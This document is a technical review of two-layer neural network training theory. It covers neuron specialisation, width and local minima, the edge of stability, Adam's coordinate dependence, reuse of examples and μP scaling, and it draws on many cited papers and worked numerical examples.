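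Once the overlaps become large after the onset of specialisation, the Gaussian description fails, and no small set of equations is known to replace it. Zhou and colleagues added a single value, shared by all the matched overlaps, to a Gaussian background. The resulting five equations reproduced training when the network started partly aligned with the teacher, but by construction they can't describe how the alignment begins.

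How neurons specialise depends on the activation. In ELU networks, several student neurons may at first align with the same teacher neuron. In tanh networks, some pairs of student neurons temporarily point in opposite directions and cancel, before all the student neurons align with their teacher neurons. ReLU neurons can settle permanently on the wrong sign, because every term of the ReLU's expansion above the linear one is even and so is the same for a teacher weight vector u and for −u. A student neuron at −u computes σ(−u·x) = σ(u·x) − u·x, which has the correct nonlinear part and the wrong linear part. With output weights fixed at 1, the network then remains at a positive loss even though each student neuron is aligned with a teacher neuron up to sign.

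## What width changes: missed features, duplicate neurons and poor minima

A wider network has more chances to learn each feature. Once it has learned them all, it also has more neurons left over, which can represent the same feature, cancel one another's outputs or shrink toward zero.

### How many neurons it takes to find every feature

Suppose that each of m neurons picks one of K features, independently and with equal chances. All of them miss a given feature with probability (1 − 1/K)ᵐ, so the expected number of missed features is K(1 − 1/K)ᵐ. For the 11 frequencies of addition modulo 23, this gives:

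| Width m | Expected number of missed frequencies |
|---|---|
| 11 | 3.9 |
| 25 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.0008 |

The chance of missing at least one feature is at most this expected number. A width of K log(K/η), the width condition in the clustered-data theorem of Abedsoltan and colleagues, keeps that chance below η. For 11 features and η = 0.01, this width is 77 neurons.

In their theorem, interchangeable clusters and a very small initialisation justify both assumptions. For modular addition, equal chances are plausible because all frequencies follow the same equations early in training and the Gaussian starting weights are not biased towards any of them. Independence is less certain. In the equations of He and colleagues, one frequency dominates a neuron only after the neuron's weights have grown a lot, and by then the neurons may be interacting. Counting the neurons at each frequency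 in a trained network could test this. With 512 neurons, independence would give each frequency 46.5 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5.

A network needs considerably more neurons when features have unequal strengths, because the weakest feature accounts for most of the misses. For neurons that follow the growth law for information exponent 4, the feature with the largest a·r² wins, where a is the feature's strength and r is its starting overlap with the neuron. If ten features have strength 1 and one has strength 0.5, the weak feature wins only about 2.6% of neurons, instead of the 9.1% it would win at equal strength. A network of 100 neurons then misses it with probability about 0.07, and reducing that probability to 0.0008 takes about 270 neurons.

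This calculation may be too pessimistic for a network whose neurons interact. In the setting of Ren and colleagues, once a student neuron has learned a teacher neuron, that teacher no longer attracts the remaining students, which move toward the other teachers instead.

### When extra neurons interfere

Interaction between neurons can also prevent a network from learning the task. In *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026) trained ReLU students on a teacher with four neurons and two inputs. Only 7 of 100 students with four neurons reached zero loss. They then retrained those seven from the same starting weights with one randomly initialised neuron added. Only about 65% of these runs succeeded, although the original four neurons had solved the task without the fifth. For a run to succeed, the fifth neuron must end up adding no error to the output,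 and until it does, it changes the error that drives the other four.

They also measured how often training failed at widths of 4 to 7, with 4,000 runs per width on a second four-neuron teacher, and compared the results with several formulas. To see how much the formulas differ, take a failure rate of 93% at width 4. The predicted failure rate at width 7 is then:

| Assumption | Predicted failure rate |
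|---|---|
| Every set of four neurons is an independent attempt | 8% |
| Each neuron independently succeeds or fails at finding its own feature | 47% |
| Only sets with no neuron in common are independent attempts | 88% |

The measured failure rates lay between the predictions of the last two formulas, so extra neurons help, but less than they would if they were independent. Interference may also matter less in large networks. When Martinelli and colleagues added weights back to a pruned image classifier, its accuracy did not fall if the weights were random, only if they were chosen to oppose the classifier's initial gradient.

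### Poor local minima

A network can also miss a feature because it settles in a local minimum with positive loss. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir studied k perpendicular ReLU teacher neurons and n students, with Gaussian inputs and all output weights fixed at 1. They ran gradient descent 1,000 times for each pair of sizes up to 20, starting from weight vectors of length about 1. The share of runs that ended in a poor minimum was:

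| Teacher neurons k | k students | k + 1 students | k + 2 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0 |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

The proof that these minima exist uses exact arithmetic to check that, at a given point, the gradient is almost zero and the loss curves upwards in every direction. A Taylor expansion then shows that there is a true minimum within a tiny distance of that point. The minima also exist for almost all random teachers of these sizes when the input dimension is high.

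One of these minima, for k = 6, shows that a low loss does not mean every student has matched a teacher neuron. Its loss is 0.025, compared with 3.89 for a network that outputs zero. Five students each have an overlap of 0.95 with a different teacher neuron, but the sixth has an overlap of −0.77 with the remaining one, so it points away from it. The loss is still low because σ(z) = σ(−z) + z. The sixth student supplies part of the σ(−z) term, and the other five lean slightly towards the missed teacher neuron and together supply most of the linear term.

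Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explained why adding one neuron can help. They split one student neuron at a poor minimum into two with the same direction, whose weight vectors add up to the original. Under a condition on the neurons' lengths, which they checked numerically, this turns the minimum into a saddle without changing the network's function.

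The reason is similar to the one that lets two students separate from the bisector. If the two copies move by z and −z, their sum rises slightly on inputs close to the crease, where w·x changes sign, and stays the same elsewhere. This reduces the loss if the network's output near the crease is too low. A single neuron can't do this, because moving it also changes its output on all the other inputs that activate it.

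Splitting a neuron removes the old minimum, but the larger network can have new ones. At a poor minimum for eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons, seven students are close to their own teachers and the other two both point partly away from the eighth teacher. In a training example from Martinelli and colleagues, a student with five neurons escaped the minimum that had trapped its four-neuron version but ended in another poor minimum. They also note that some regions around a split neuron can still attract training, even though the loss can be lowered from other points on the same flat set.

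In one count of the flat sets that arise from duplicate neurons, sets of global minima outnumber sets of saddles inherited from narrower networks once the student is about 1.5 times as wide as the teacher. This fits the finding that wide students succeed more often, but the count doesn't give the probability of success, which also depends on how many starting points lead to each set.

### Neurons that share a feature

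The output weights determine what surplus neurons can do at zero loss. If output weights can be negative, two neurons with the same input weights and output weights of 1 and −1 cancel exactly, whatever their direction. Neurons cannot cancel if all output weights are fixed at 1. For that case, Safran and colleagues proved that with perpendicular ReLU teachers, every student neuron at zero loss is a nonnegative multiple of one teacher neuron, and the multiples of each teacher add up to 1. Every student neuron of nonzero length has therefore specialised, however wide the network is.

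The last part of training is slower when several student neurons learn the same teacher neuron. Xu and Du (2023), in *Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron*, considered one ReLU teacher neuron and n students with output weights of 1. The loss falls exponentially when n = 1, but they proved that for every n ≥ 2 it falls like t⁻³ from a small random start, with matching upper and lower bounds.

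Two students are enough to see why. Let the teacher be u, of length 1, and place the students at u/2 + z and u/2 − z, with z perpendicular to u and of length ζ. Wherever both students are active, or neither is, their sum equals the teacher's output exactly. They make an error only on a thin wedge of inputs that activates one student but not the other. The wedge contains a share of inputs proportional to ζ, and the error there is also proportional to ζ, so the mean squared error is proportional to ζ³. For small ζ, gradient flow gives

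dζ/dt = −(2/π)ζ².

Its solution falls like 1/t, and the loss therefore falls like 1/t³. A single student displaced by ζ makes an error of order ζ on about half of all inputs. Its loss is proportional to ζ², and ζ shrinks exponentially. Starting from ζ = 0.1:

| Time | Loss, one student | Loss, two students | Overlap of each of the two students with the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0004 | 0.981 |
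| 10 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁴ | 0.993 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.9996 |

The slowdown affects the precision of the fit but hardly matters for specialisation, since both students are almost perfectly aligned by the time it becomes noticeable. Xu and Du prove that all the students first turn towards the teacher while they are short, then grow until their combined length matches the teacher's, and finally lose their remaining differences at the slow rate. To bring all angles down to order 0.1 in the first phase, the proof requires extremely small initial lengths, of order 10⁻⁵⁰/n, although their simulations show the same rate with an initial standard deviation of 0.1 per weight.

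The rate depends on the kink in the ReLU. With a smooth activation, the two students' error is spread over all inputs and proportional to ζ², so the loss is proportional to ζ⁴, and the same reasoning gives a rate of t⁻². Xu and Du mention that others had observed this rate for the erf activation.

### Neurons that fade away

Students do not always share a teacher, even when they compute the same function at the start. In *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks*, Wang (2026) gave m students the same initial direction, at most 60° from a single teacher, and the same contribution a|w| = 1/m. Only the balance between the two layers, δ = a² − |w|², differed. Gradient flow keeps δ constant, and each neuron's direction turns at a speed proportional to a/|w|.

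In one experiment with eight students, Wang set δ = 32 for one student and −32 for the other seven. The first has a large output weight (5.66) and short input weights (0.022), and the others have the reverse. For the same error, all eight change their contribution equally fast, but the first turns about 65,000 times as fast as the others. It reaches the teacher while the others have barely turned. As it fits the target, the error that could have turned the others disappears and they are left pointing in the wrong direction, so their contributions have to vanish for the loss to reach zero. If all eight students have the same δ, they stay identical and each ends with one eighth of the teacher.

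Wang proved this outcome for any number of students, if the imbalance is large enough for that width. After a short initial period, the loss falls exponentially because the students no longer share the feature. When a neuron fades in this way, its output weight goes to zero, but the length of its input weight vector tends to √32 ≈ 5.66 here, so one cannot tell from the input weights alone that the neuron is redundant.

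The theorem assumes one teacher and nearly identical students. Wang also trained eight students with different directions on two teachers in ten dimensions. When one fast-turning student started near each teacher, they learned the teachers in all 20 runs at every imbalance tested. Swapping which students turned fast changed which ones specialised. When both fast students started nearer the same teacher, other students sometimes kept part of the second feature. In a linear network with two hidden neurons, Jarvis and colleagues likewise found that specialisation was more likely when the faster neuron's layers were more imbalanced than the slower one's.

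Differences in starting direction can have a similar effect. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analysed ReLU classifiers and argued that a neuron at angle δ to its target direction grows like exp(c·t·cos δ) before the loss drops. For example, by the time a neuron with a cosine of 0.9 has grown 1,000-fold, one with a cosine of 0.5 has grown only 46-fold. The first neurons to grow then reduce the error, leaving little for the others to correct.

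This probably overstates the lead, because the formula holds the angles fixed. The slower neuron keeps turning, and once it is aligned it grows at the same rate as the other. The final shares that Tsikouras and colleagues derived for a linear target were much closer to equal.

Pinson tested the account with 250 neurons on greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. Training on 200 images from a small initialisation produced many parallel neurons. Merging those with a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 reduced the network to 150 neurons and raised the loss by only 0.1%. With a more usual initialisation scale (a standard deviation of 0.01), merging neurons affected the loss, both for 200 images and for 2,000. Early alignment still predicted which neurons would end up largest, though less clearly. Duplicates that can be merged with little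 effect on the loss therefore seem to depend on small initialisation, while early alignment matters more widely.

### Which teachers a student can find

Whether a student finds all the features also depends on how they are arranged. Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, compared three kinds of teacher:

- **Maximally dissimilar:** the weight vectors point in directions as different as possible without being exact opposites, and half of the output weights are 1 and half −1.
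- **Standard:** the weight vectors have random Gaussian directions, the output weights have random signs, and there are no biases.
- **Minimally dissimilar:** all weight vectors lie within a cone of angle π/8 (22.5°), all output weights are 1, and only the biases are spread out.

The experiments varied the number of teacher neurons from 2 to 16 with two inputs, and the number of inputs from 2 to 16 with four teacher neurons. Fifty students were trained for each teacher, and a run counted as successful if its loss fell below 10⁻¹⁸. In almost every setting, students of the same width as the teacher succeeded most often with maximally dissimilar teachers and least often with minimally dissimilar ones. Success became rarer with more teacher neurons and more common with more inputs. Softplus and tanh networks gave similar results.

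The failures were of two types. In some, the crease of a student neuron had moved beyond all the training points, so the neuron was either inactive or linear on all of them. In others, every crease lay within the data but the network was in a poor minimum. Similar teachers caused more of the first type and dissimilar teachers more of the second. Dissimilar teachers with equal signs and similar teachers with mixed signs both had only slightly higher success rates than minimally dissimilar teachers, so a high success rate requires both varied directions and varied signs.

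An analysis of two student neurons learning from two teacher neurons, all without biases, helps to separate these effects. It assumes unlimited Gaussian data and student output weights that adjust instantly. If the teachers have equal output weights, there are no poor minima. If the teachers' output weights have opposite signs, there are minima at which both students align with the same teacher. Both students then count as specialised, although the network has missed the other teacher's feature.

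In ordinary training on finite data, students of equal-sign teachers also failed often, which suggests that the cause is neurons leaving the data. In support of this, training the output weights faster and the hidden biases more slowly left fewer neurons outside the data and raised the success rate, whereas switching to Adam did not. Some missed features therefore result from the training procedure, so widening the network is not the only remedy. The starting overlap between student and teacher predicted success better than chance, but not which runs would end in a poor minimum within the data.

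### Teachers that no practical width can learn

Gradient descent can't learn some small networks at any practical width. Surbhi Goel and colleagues proved in 2020 that, even for Gaussian inputs, gradient descent on the squared loss can't learn every two-layer network of polynomial size in polynomial time. For labels of ±1, their result covers all statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages known to within a small error.

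Cancellation between neurons can create such targets. For example, suppose four neurons have weight vectors (±1, ±1)/√2 on two coordinates, and each output weight is the product of the neuron's two signs. Their linear parts cancel. Similarly, 2ᵏ neurons with all possible sign patterns on k coordinates cancel every term of degree below k. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, a network of 1,024 neurons has no signal below degree 10. Targets built on different sets of ten coordinates are uncorrelated, so an average that tests for one set provides no information about another, and there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sets.

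A student with polynomially many neurons has the same problem, because its gradients are averages of the same kind. The bound doesn't necessarily cover methods that work with individual examples. But as Martinelli and colleagues recall, finding the best weights for a narrow network on an arbitrary training set is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm of any kind can do it efficiently.

These worst-case results do not rule out theorems about particular teachers. Safran and Shamir note that Shamir's earlier hardness results do not apply under strong assumptions about both the inputs and the teacher, such as their own assumptions of Gaussian inputs and perpendicular teacher neurons. A theorem showing that gradient descent learns efficiently has to restrict the teacher, for example by fixing the number of its neurons, the angles between them or the signs of their output weights.

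## Where standard training departs from the theory

Most of the theorems assume gradient flow or very small steps, and many also assume fresh data and a 1/m output factor. People usually train with large steps and Adam, pass over the same data many times, use a library's default initialisation and have more than two layers. Each of these choices invalidates a particular step in the proofs, though many of the predictions still hold.

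### Large steps and the edge of stability

On the quadratic loss L(x) = ½Sx², one gradient descent step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. Gradient flow shrinks x toward zero for every positive S, but gradient descent does so only if S is below 2/η, which is 200 when η = 0.01. At S = 190 the factor is −0.9, so x changes sign at every step but shrinks in magnitude. At S = 210 the factor is −1.1, and the magnitude of x grows more than 100-fold in 50 steps. For a general loss, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives, called the sharpness, replaces S.

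Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, trained a vision transformer by gradient descent on its whole training set with η = 0.01. The sharpness climbed to 200, which equals 2/η, by about step 2,900 and then hovered there. In this regime, called the edge of stability, the loss rose and fell from step to step but decreased in the long run. Until then, gradient flow had followed gradient descent closely, much more closely than guaranteed by the known error bounds, which grow exponentially with time. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, argues that the cumulative change in loss along the path forces the curvature towards 2/η.

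An example from Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, shows why training does not blow up. The loss is

f(x, y) = ½(x + y)x² − ε(x + y), with ε = 0.01 and η = 0.3.

The loss L(x, y) = ½yx² − εy, with ε = 0.01, has a valley along x = 0, and the curvature across the valley is y. The derivative in y is ½x² − ε, so while x is tiny, gradient descent with step size η = 0.3 raises y by about 0.003 per step. Once y passes 2/η ≈ 6.67, x oscillates with growing size. When x² exceeds 2ε = 0.02, the derivative in y becomes positive and y falls again. On average, y stays near 6.67 and x² near 0.02. Under gradient flow, x does not oscillate, so y would rise forever.

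The central flow of Cohen and colleagues describes the average path in general:

dθ/dt = −η(∇L + ½σ²∇S).

Here σ², the mean square of the oscillation, is zero while the sharpness S is below 2/η. At the threshold, σ² takes the value that stops S from rising, so the central flow is gradient flow confined to the region where S ≤ 2/η. The flow predicted the smoothed path of several architectures, including the size of the oscillations, but became less accurate for very large η and after large spikes in the loss.

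Cohen and colleagues derived the equation heuristically, and only for training on the full dataset. Berthier recovers it as a limit for steep valleys, using a formal expansion that he calls strong evidence rather than proof. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) extends the equation to momentum and Adam. In its test on a small network trained with AdamW, the new flow followed the iterates more closely than a flow without oscillations.

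### What large steps change for a neuron

Gradient flow keeps a² − |w|² constant for a ReLU neuron, and several of the small-initialisation arguments depend on this. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives a short proof for networks of any depth. Scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor leaves the loss unchanged, so the squared norms of the two layers change at the same rate. With a finite step size η, the first-order terms still cancel, but each step changes a² − |w|² by η² times the difference between the squared gradients of a and w.

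The loss √(1 + (xy)²), which describes a single linear neuron with weights x and y, shows how much this can matter. Every point with x = 0 is a minimum, and its sharpness is y². From the start (1, 3), the methods end at different minima:

| Method | Final y | Sharpness there | Threshold 2/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | 2.83 | 8.0 | none |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.1 | 2.79 | 7.8 | 20 |
| Gradient descent, η = 0.5 | 1.85 | 3.4 | 4 |

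*Rod Flow* (2026) uses this loss to show that gradient descent leaves a minimum that is too sharp, whereas gradient flow converges to it however sharp it is. The same limit on sharpness applies to the unbalanced neurons in Wang's experiment on eight students. With squared loss and standard Gaussian inputs, a ReLU neuron with output weight 5.66 gives the loss a curvature of 5.66²/2 = 16, so step sizes above 0.125 would make gradient descent unstable.

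Learning a useful neuron can even require a large step size. In *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"*, Ahn, Bubeck and colleagues (2022) put a signal of +λ or −λ into one random coordinate of a noisy input and trained a network to predict the signal's sign. Each ReLU neuron reads one coordinate, and all the neurons share a bias b. A negative b lets the neurons respond to the signal but not the noise. With d = 200 coordinates, b became clearly negative only for step sizes above about 8π/d² = 0.00063, even though all runs covered the same total training time.

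The threshold comes from a reduced model with two variables, b and the scaled sum A of the output weights. Its loss is ℓ(A·g(b)), where ℓ is a symmetric version of the logistic loss with curvature ¼ at zero, and g(b) is the average of max(z + b, 0) over Gaussian noise z. The effective step size for A is 2d²η, so A is stable only if

2d²η · g(b)²/4 ≤ 2.

At b = 0, g² = 1/(2π), which gives the threshold η ≤ 8π/d². When η is below this threshold, A settles at zero and b stops moving. When η is above it, A oscillates, and b decreases whether A is positive or negative, until g(b) is small enough for stability. If η is twice the threshold, b must fall to about −0.26.

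Ahn and colleagues proved the transition only for the reduced model. They also observed biases falling while the loss oscillated in a deep image classifier and in a two-layer network that had to learn the relevant directions. Gradient flow does not learn this feature at all, so the central flow's corrections can affect both the path of training and the neurons the network learns.

### One or a few very large steps

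Some theories avoid long training runs by analysing a handful of huge steps. At a random start with a small output, the first gradient step moves neuron j in proportion to

aⱼ · (average of y·σ′(wⱼ·x)·x).

In a Hermite expansion of σ′, the constant term contributes the average of y·x, which points in the same direction for every neuron. The linear term depends on wⱼ, so it can move different neurons towards different features, but its useful part is shorter by a factor of about √d. Each further degree shortens the useful part by another factor of about √d. An average over n examples has a random error of length about √(d/n), so the degree-k part of the signal exceeds this error only when n is above about dᵏ.

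This matches the theorems of Dandi and colleagues. With a batch proportional to d, one giant step learns a single direction. Neurons need at least d² examples to specialise to several directions, and d^ℓ to learn the hardest ones, where ℓ is the leap index. If the target is the sum of two equally weighted ReLU teachers, the single direction learned from the smaller batch is their bisector, as in the early collapse that Li and colleagues proved for gradient flow.

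Several giant steps with fresh batches of order d can learn more directions, if each new direction is linearly connected to the ones already learned. On the leap-1 target x₁ + x₁x₂, the network learns x₁ in the first step and x₂ in the second, but on x₁ + x₂x₃ it learns only x₁. One-pass SGD with small steps also learns targets like x₁ + x₁x₂ from about d examples, but takes about d steps instead of a few. In simulations with 256 inputs, a network trained with one giant step fit x₁ + x₁x₂ much better than a network with random features, but had no such advantage on x₁ + x₂x₃.

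When the width is proportional to d, Ba and colleagues showed in 2022 that one step adds approximately a rank-one matrix to the input weights. Moniri and Hassani (2026), in *Feature Learning in Linear-Width Two-Layer Networks*, worked out the second step. For step sizes m^α₁ and m^α₂, with both exponents below ½, the second update adds up to

⌊α₂/(½ − α₁)⌋

learned directions. Exponents of 0.25 and 0.3 give one direction, and 0.4 and 0.45 give four. These directions appear as outlying singular values of the whole weight matrix, so the theorem describes the subspace that the neurons share rather than the specialisation of any one of them.

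More steps help to remove noise, but too many leave all neurons with the same feature. In the analysis of Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks Learn Generic Multi-Index Models Near Information-Theoretic Limit*, neurons are nearly independent early in training, and each step multiplies a neuron by roughly the same matrix. Suppose this matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.8 for two features and 0.2 for each of 10,000 noise directions, and that a neuron starts with equal components in all of them:

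| Steps | First feature | Second feature | All noise together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.64 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.00001 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.00001 | negligible |

If the input layer stops training at an intermediate time, the noise is gone but the neurons still span both features, and the output layer then learns the target. For a broad class of polynomial targets, Zhang and colleagues proved that this takes a number of examples nearly proportional to d, the best possible order. The timing matters because training continues after the useful features have appeared, whereas a theorem about subspace recovery only has to cover training up to that point.

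### Adam and the choice of axes

Adam divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Without these averages, every weight moves by the same amount at each step, in a direction determined by the sign of its gradient. This simplified method, called sign descent, is the usual model for proofs about Adam.

Rotating the parameters rotates the path of SGD but not that of Adam (*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, 2024). For a gradient of (1, 0.05), sign descent, a simplified form of Adam, moves along (1, 1). A small rotation of the problem can flip the sign of the second component and turn the update by a right angle. Arguments that reduce a neuron to its overlap with a teacher rely on rotational symmetry, so they don't apply to Adam.

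For a product of two scalar weights u and v, gradient flow conserves u² − v², while sign descent conserves |u| − |v|. Numerical tests in *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) suggest that larger two-layer linear networks have no conserved quantity under Adam's flow. Sign descent should also weaken competition between neurons, because two small scalar neurons of unequal size grow by the same amount and end up nearly equal, whereas gradient flow preserves their ratio during early growth.

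There is a direct comparison of the features in two-layer ReLU networks. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, used one cluster of negative examples on the left of a plane and two clusters of positive examples, at the upper right and the lower right. The output weights were fixed at ±1. They proved where every neuron's direction ends up, apart from exceptional starts:

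| Output weight | Gradient flow | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, neuron starts in the upper half | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 |
| Positive, neuron starts in the lower half | (1, 0) | (1, −1)/√2 |
| Negative | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

In their simulation, the positive clusters lay in the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). A neuron at (1, 0) has overlap 0.6 with each, so it has specialised to neither. A neuron at (1, 1)/√2 has overlap 0.99 with the upper cluster and −0.14 with the lower one. In a network of 100 neurons, gradient descent and full Adam with momentum each gave its predicted directions. Gradient descent learned a straight decision boundary, whereas Adam learned one that bent around the negative cluster. The proofs use the loss −y·f(x), under which the neurons never interact, but Vasudeva and colleagues found the same contrast with more realistic losses and data.

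Adam's advantage in this example depends on the coordinate axes. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?*, DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett (2025) rotated the same data by 5.6°. Adam then learned a straight boundary that was worse than the one gradient descent learned. For example, suppose the gradient for positive neurons is (1, 0.05) in the upper half and (1, −0.05) in the lower half. After the rotation these become (0.99, 0.15) and (1.00, 0.05), so the signs now match and both groups move along (1, 1). The effect persisted with finite samples, trained biases and trained output weights. DePavia and colleagues restored the bent boundary by first rotating the parameters to axes computed from typical gradients.

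Adam seems to benefit from the standard parameter coordinates of real networks. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) reports that Adam trained a 125-million-parameter GPT-2 model significantly worse after a random rotation of the parameters.

Adam does not approach gradient flow as its step size shrinks. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) fitted a two-layer linear network (a product of two matrices) to data from four hyperspectral images. As the step size fell, the distance between Adam's solution and gradient descent's levelled off at roughly 500 to 6,000 times the distance between two gradient-descent runs with different step sizes.

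Adam seems to depart from the theory mainly because it rescales each weight separately. In a separate task, recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it, Adam's relative error was 0.57. Using one shared rescaling instead reduced the error to 0.20. Singh also proved that in continuous time a shared rescaling changes only how fast the weights move along the gradient-flow path, so theorems about the path or its endpoint still hold.

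The evidence that the theory's predictions hold under ordinary Adam is experimental. The competition argument assumes gradient flow, but ReLU neurons trained with AdamW on modular addition still ended with one frequency each.

### Repeated examples

One-pass theories assume that each example is independent of the current weights. Once an example has influenced the weights, its gradient is no longer an unbiased estimate of the population gradient. Reusing the example can speed up learning considerably.

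Arnaboldi, Dandi and colleagues (2024), in *Repetita Iuvant*, take two gradient steps on each example before moving to the next. With the loss 1 − y·f(x) and output weight 1, the first step changes w to w + ρyσ′(w·x)x. Because |x|² is about d, the neuron's input on the same example changes from w·x to about

w·x + ρd·yσ′(w·x).

With ρ of order 1/d, this change is of order 1. The second gradient is yσ′(…)x, with σ′ evaluated at the new input. Its Taylor expansion contains a term proportional to y²σ′(w·x)σ″(w·x)x and terms with higher powers of y, so the second step trains on transformed labels such as y² as well as on y itself.

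For y = He₄(u·x), the label has no component below degree 4. Its square does:

He₄² = He₈ + 16He₆ + 72He₄ + 96He₂ + 24.

The He₂ term gives the neuron a degree-2 signal. Arnaboldi and colleagues proved that, with suitable step sizes, such a method needs at most about d log² d examples to reach an overlap of order 1 for any polynomial target. For d = 1,000 and constants set to 1, that is about 48,000 examples, compared with a billion for one-pass SGD at information exponent 4. Sparse parities remain hard because their labels are ±1, so y² = 1 and the transformation adds no information.

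Reusing a batch has a similar effect in wide networks trained with two giant gradient steps. Moniri and Hassani proved that the network learns only directions with a linear signal if the second step uses a fresh batch, but can also learn directions without one if it reuses the first batch.

The cost of many passes is overfitting, but features can appear long before it does. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, followed gradient flow on a fixed training set with noisy labels. Their network had mean-field scaling, the target depended on one direction, and the number of examples was proportional to md. They found three periods, in units of mean-field time:

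| Time t | Features and error |
|---|---|
| Order 1 | The network learns the relevant direction. Training and test error fall together. |
| Between 1 and m | Training error falls slowly. Test error stays roughly constant. |
| Order m and later | Training error goes to zero. Test error rises to that of a kernel method. |

In the last period, the network loses the benefit of the features it had learned, which is called feature unlearning. To fit the noise, the output weights must grow from a total size of order 1 to order √m, including the factor 1/m, which takes a time of order m. If the training set grows in proportion to the width, the period before overfitting is therefore about 100 times as long at a width of 10,000 as at a width of 100.

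The calculation replaces the fitting errors with Gaussian random functions that have the same mean and covariance. Montanari and Urbani report that it describes real two-layer networks well, and they prove two simpler results that support the separation of timescales. The mean-field limit on the population loss describes the first period, so its predictions can hold for a network that later overfits. Measuring neurons only after the training error reaches zero may miss the period when the features were most useful.

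### Default initialisation, μP and width

A common default initializes each weight randomly at a size of about 1/√(number of inputs to its neuron). The output weights of a two-layer network with m hidden neurons then start at about 1/√m, as in lazy scaling. Ordinary gradient descent also uses the same learning rate in both layers. Because the effects of changing all m output weights add up, this rate must be at most of order 1/m to keep a single step from changing the output too much.

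The maximal-update parameterisation, μP, instead starts the output weights at about 1/m. For gradient descent, it multiplies the learning rate of the input layer by m and divides that of the output layer by m. For m = 10,000, with errors and activations of order 1 and factors of d left out:

| | Default, one learning rate | μP |
|---|---|---|
| Starting size of an output weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Learning rate of the input layer | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
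| Learning rate of the output layer | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Movement of a neuron's input weights in one step | 0.000001 | 1 |
| Relative change of an output weight in one step | 1% | 100% |

Under the default parametrization, the output layer fits the data while the first layer hardly changes. Under μP, both layers change substantially. In two-layer networks, μP is the same as the mean-field scaling if each output weight is written as aⱼ/m, so mean-field theorems apply directly to two-layer networks trained with μP.

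Adam changes this comparison because it divides out the size of the gradient. Each input weight moves by about one learning rate per step, however small the output weights are. Under μP with Adam, the input layer's learning rate therefore stays constant as the width grows, and only the output layer's rate falls as 1/m. For the same reason, default initialisation makes a network less lazy under Adam than under plain gradient descent, which is consistent with the specialised neurons in He and colleagues' modular-addition networks.

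Glasgow and colleagues made the most direct measurements of agreement across widths in two-layer networks. In their simulations, the squared error between a network's output and that of the mean-field limit fell at least as fast as 1/m, where m is the width. If two independently initialised networks of widths 1,000 and 4,000 each have a squared error of 1/m, their outputs differ by about √(1/1,000 + 1/4,000) = 0.035. Neuron positions agreed less well as training went on. The simulations used synthetic tasks and mean-field scaling. Montanari and Urbani's calculation implies that, on a fixed noisy training set, agreement should end when the narrower network begins to overfit.

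### Adding a third layer

In a two-layer network, each neuron has d input weights and one output weight whatever the width, so a distribution over a fixed space can describe the network. A neuron in a second hidden layer has one input weight for each neuron in the first, so its number of weights grows with the width. Its inputs also change as the first layer learns.

Chen and colleagues solve the first problem by describing each second-layer neuron by the function it computes, and avoid the second by keeping the first layer fixed at its random initial weights. In the infinite-width limit, the network follows a gradient flow over functions, with a kernel that changes during training. If this kernel stays positive definite, the training loss falls exponentially, but the result does not describe how individual neurons change.

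Specialisation also needs a different measure in deeper layers. A second-layer neuron's weights multiply the outputs of first-layer neurons, so their inner product with a direction in input space has no meaning. One would have to compare the neuron's activations with a candidate feature, as some studies of two-layer networks with correlated inputs already do.

Some findings carry over to deeper networks. The balance between neighbouring ReLU layers is conserved under gradient flow at any depth, and the central flow has tracked the training of transformers and other deep architectures. Adam's dependence on the coordinate axes also appears in attention layers, whose scores depend only on the product of two weight matrices. Singh trained copies of a transformer from different factorisations of the same product. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but with Adam they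 separated at the first step, and their products differed by 56% by the end of training.
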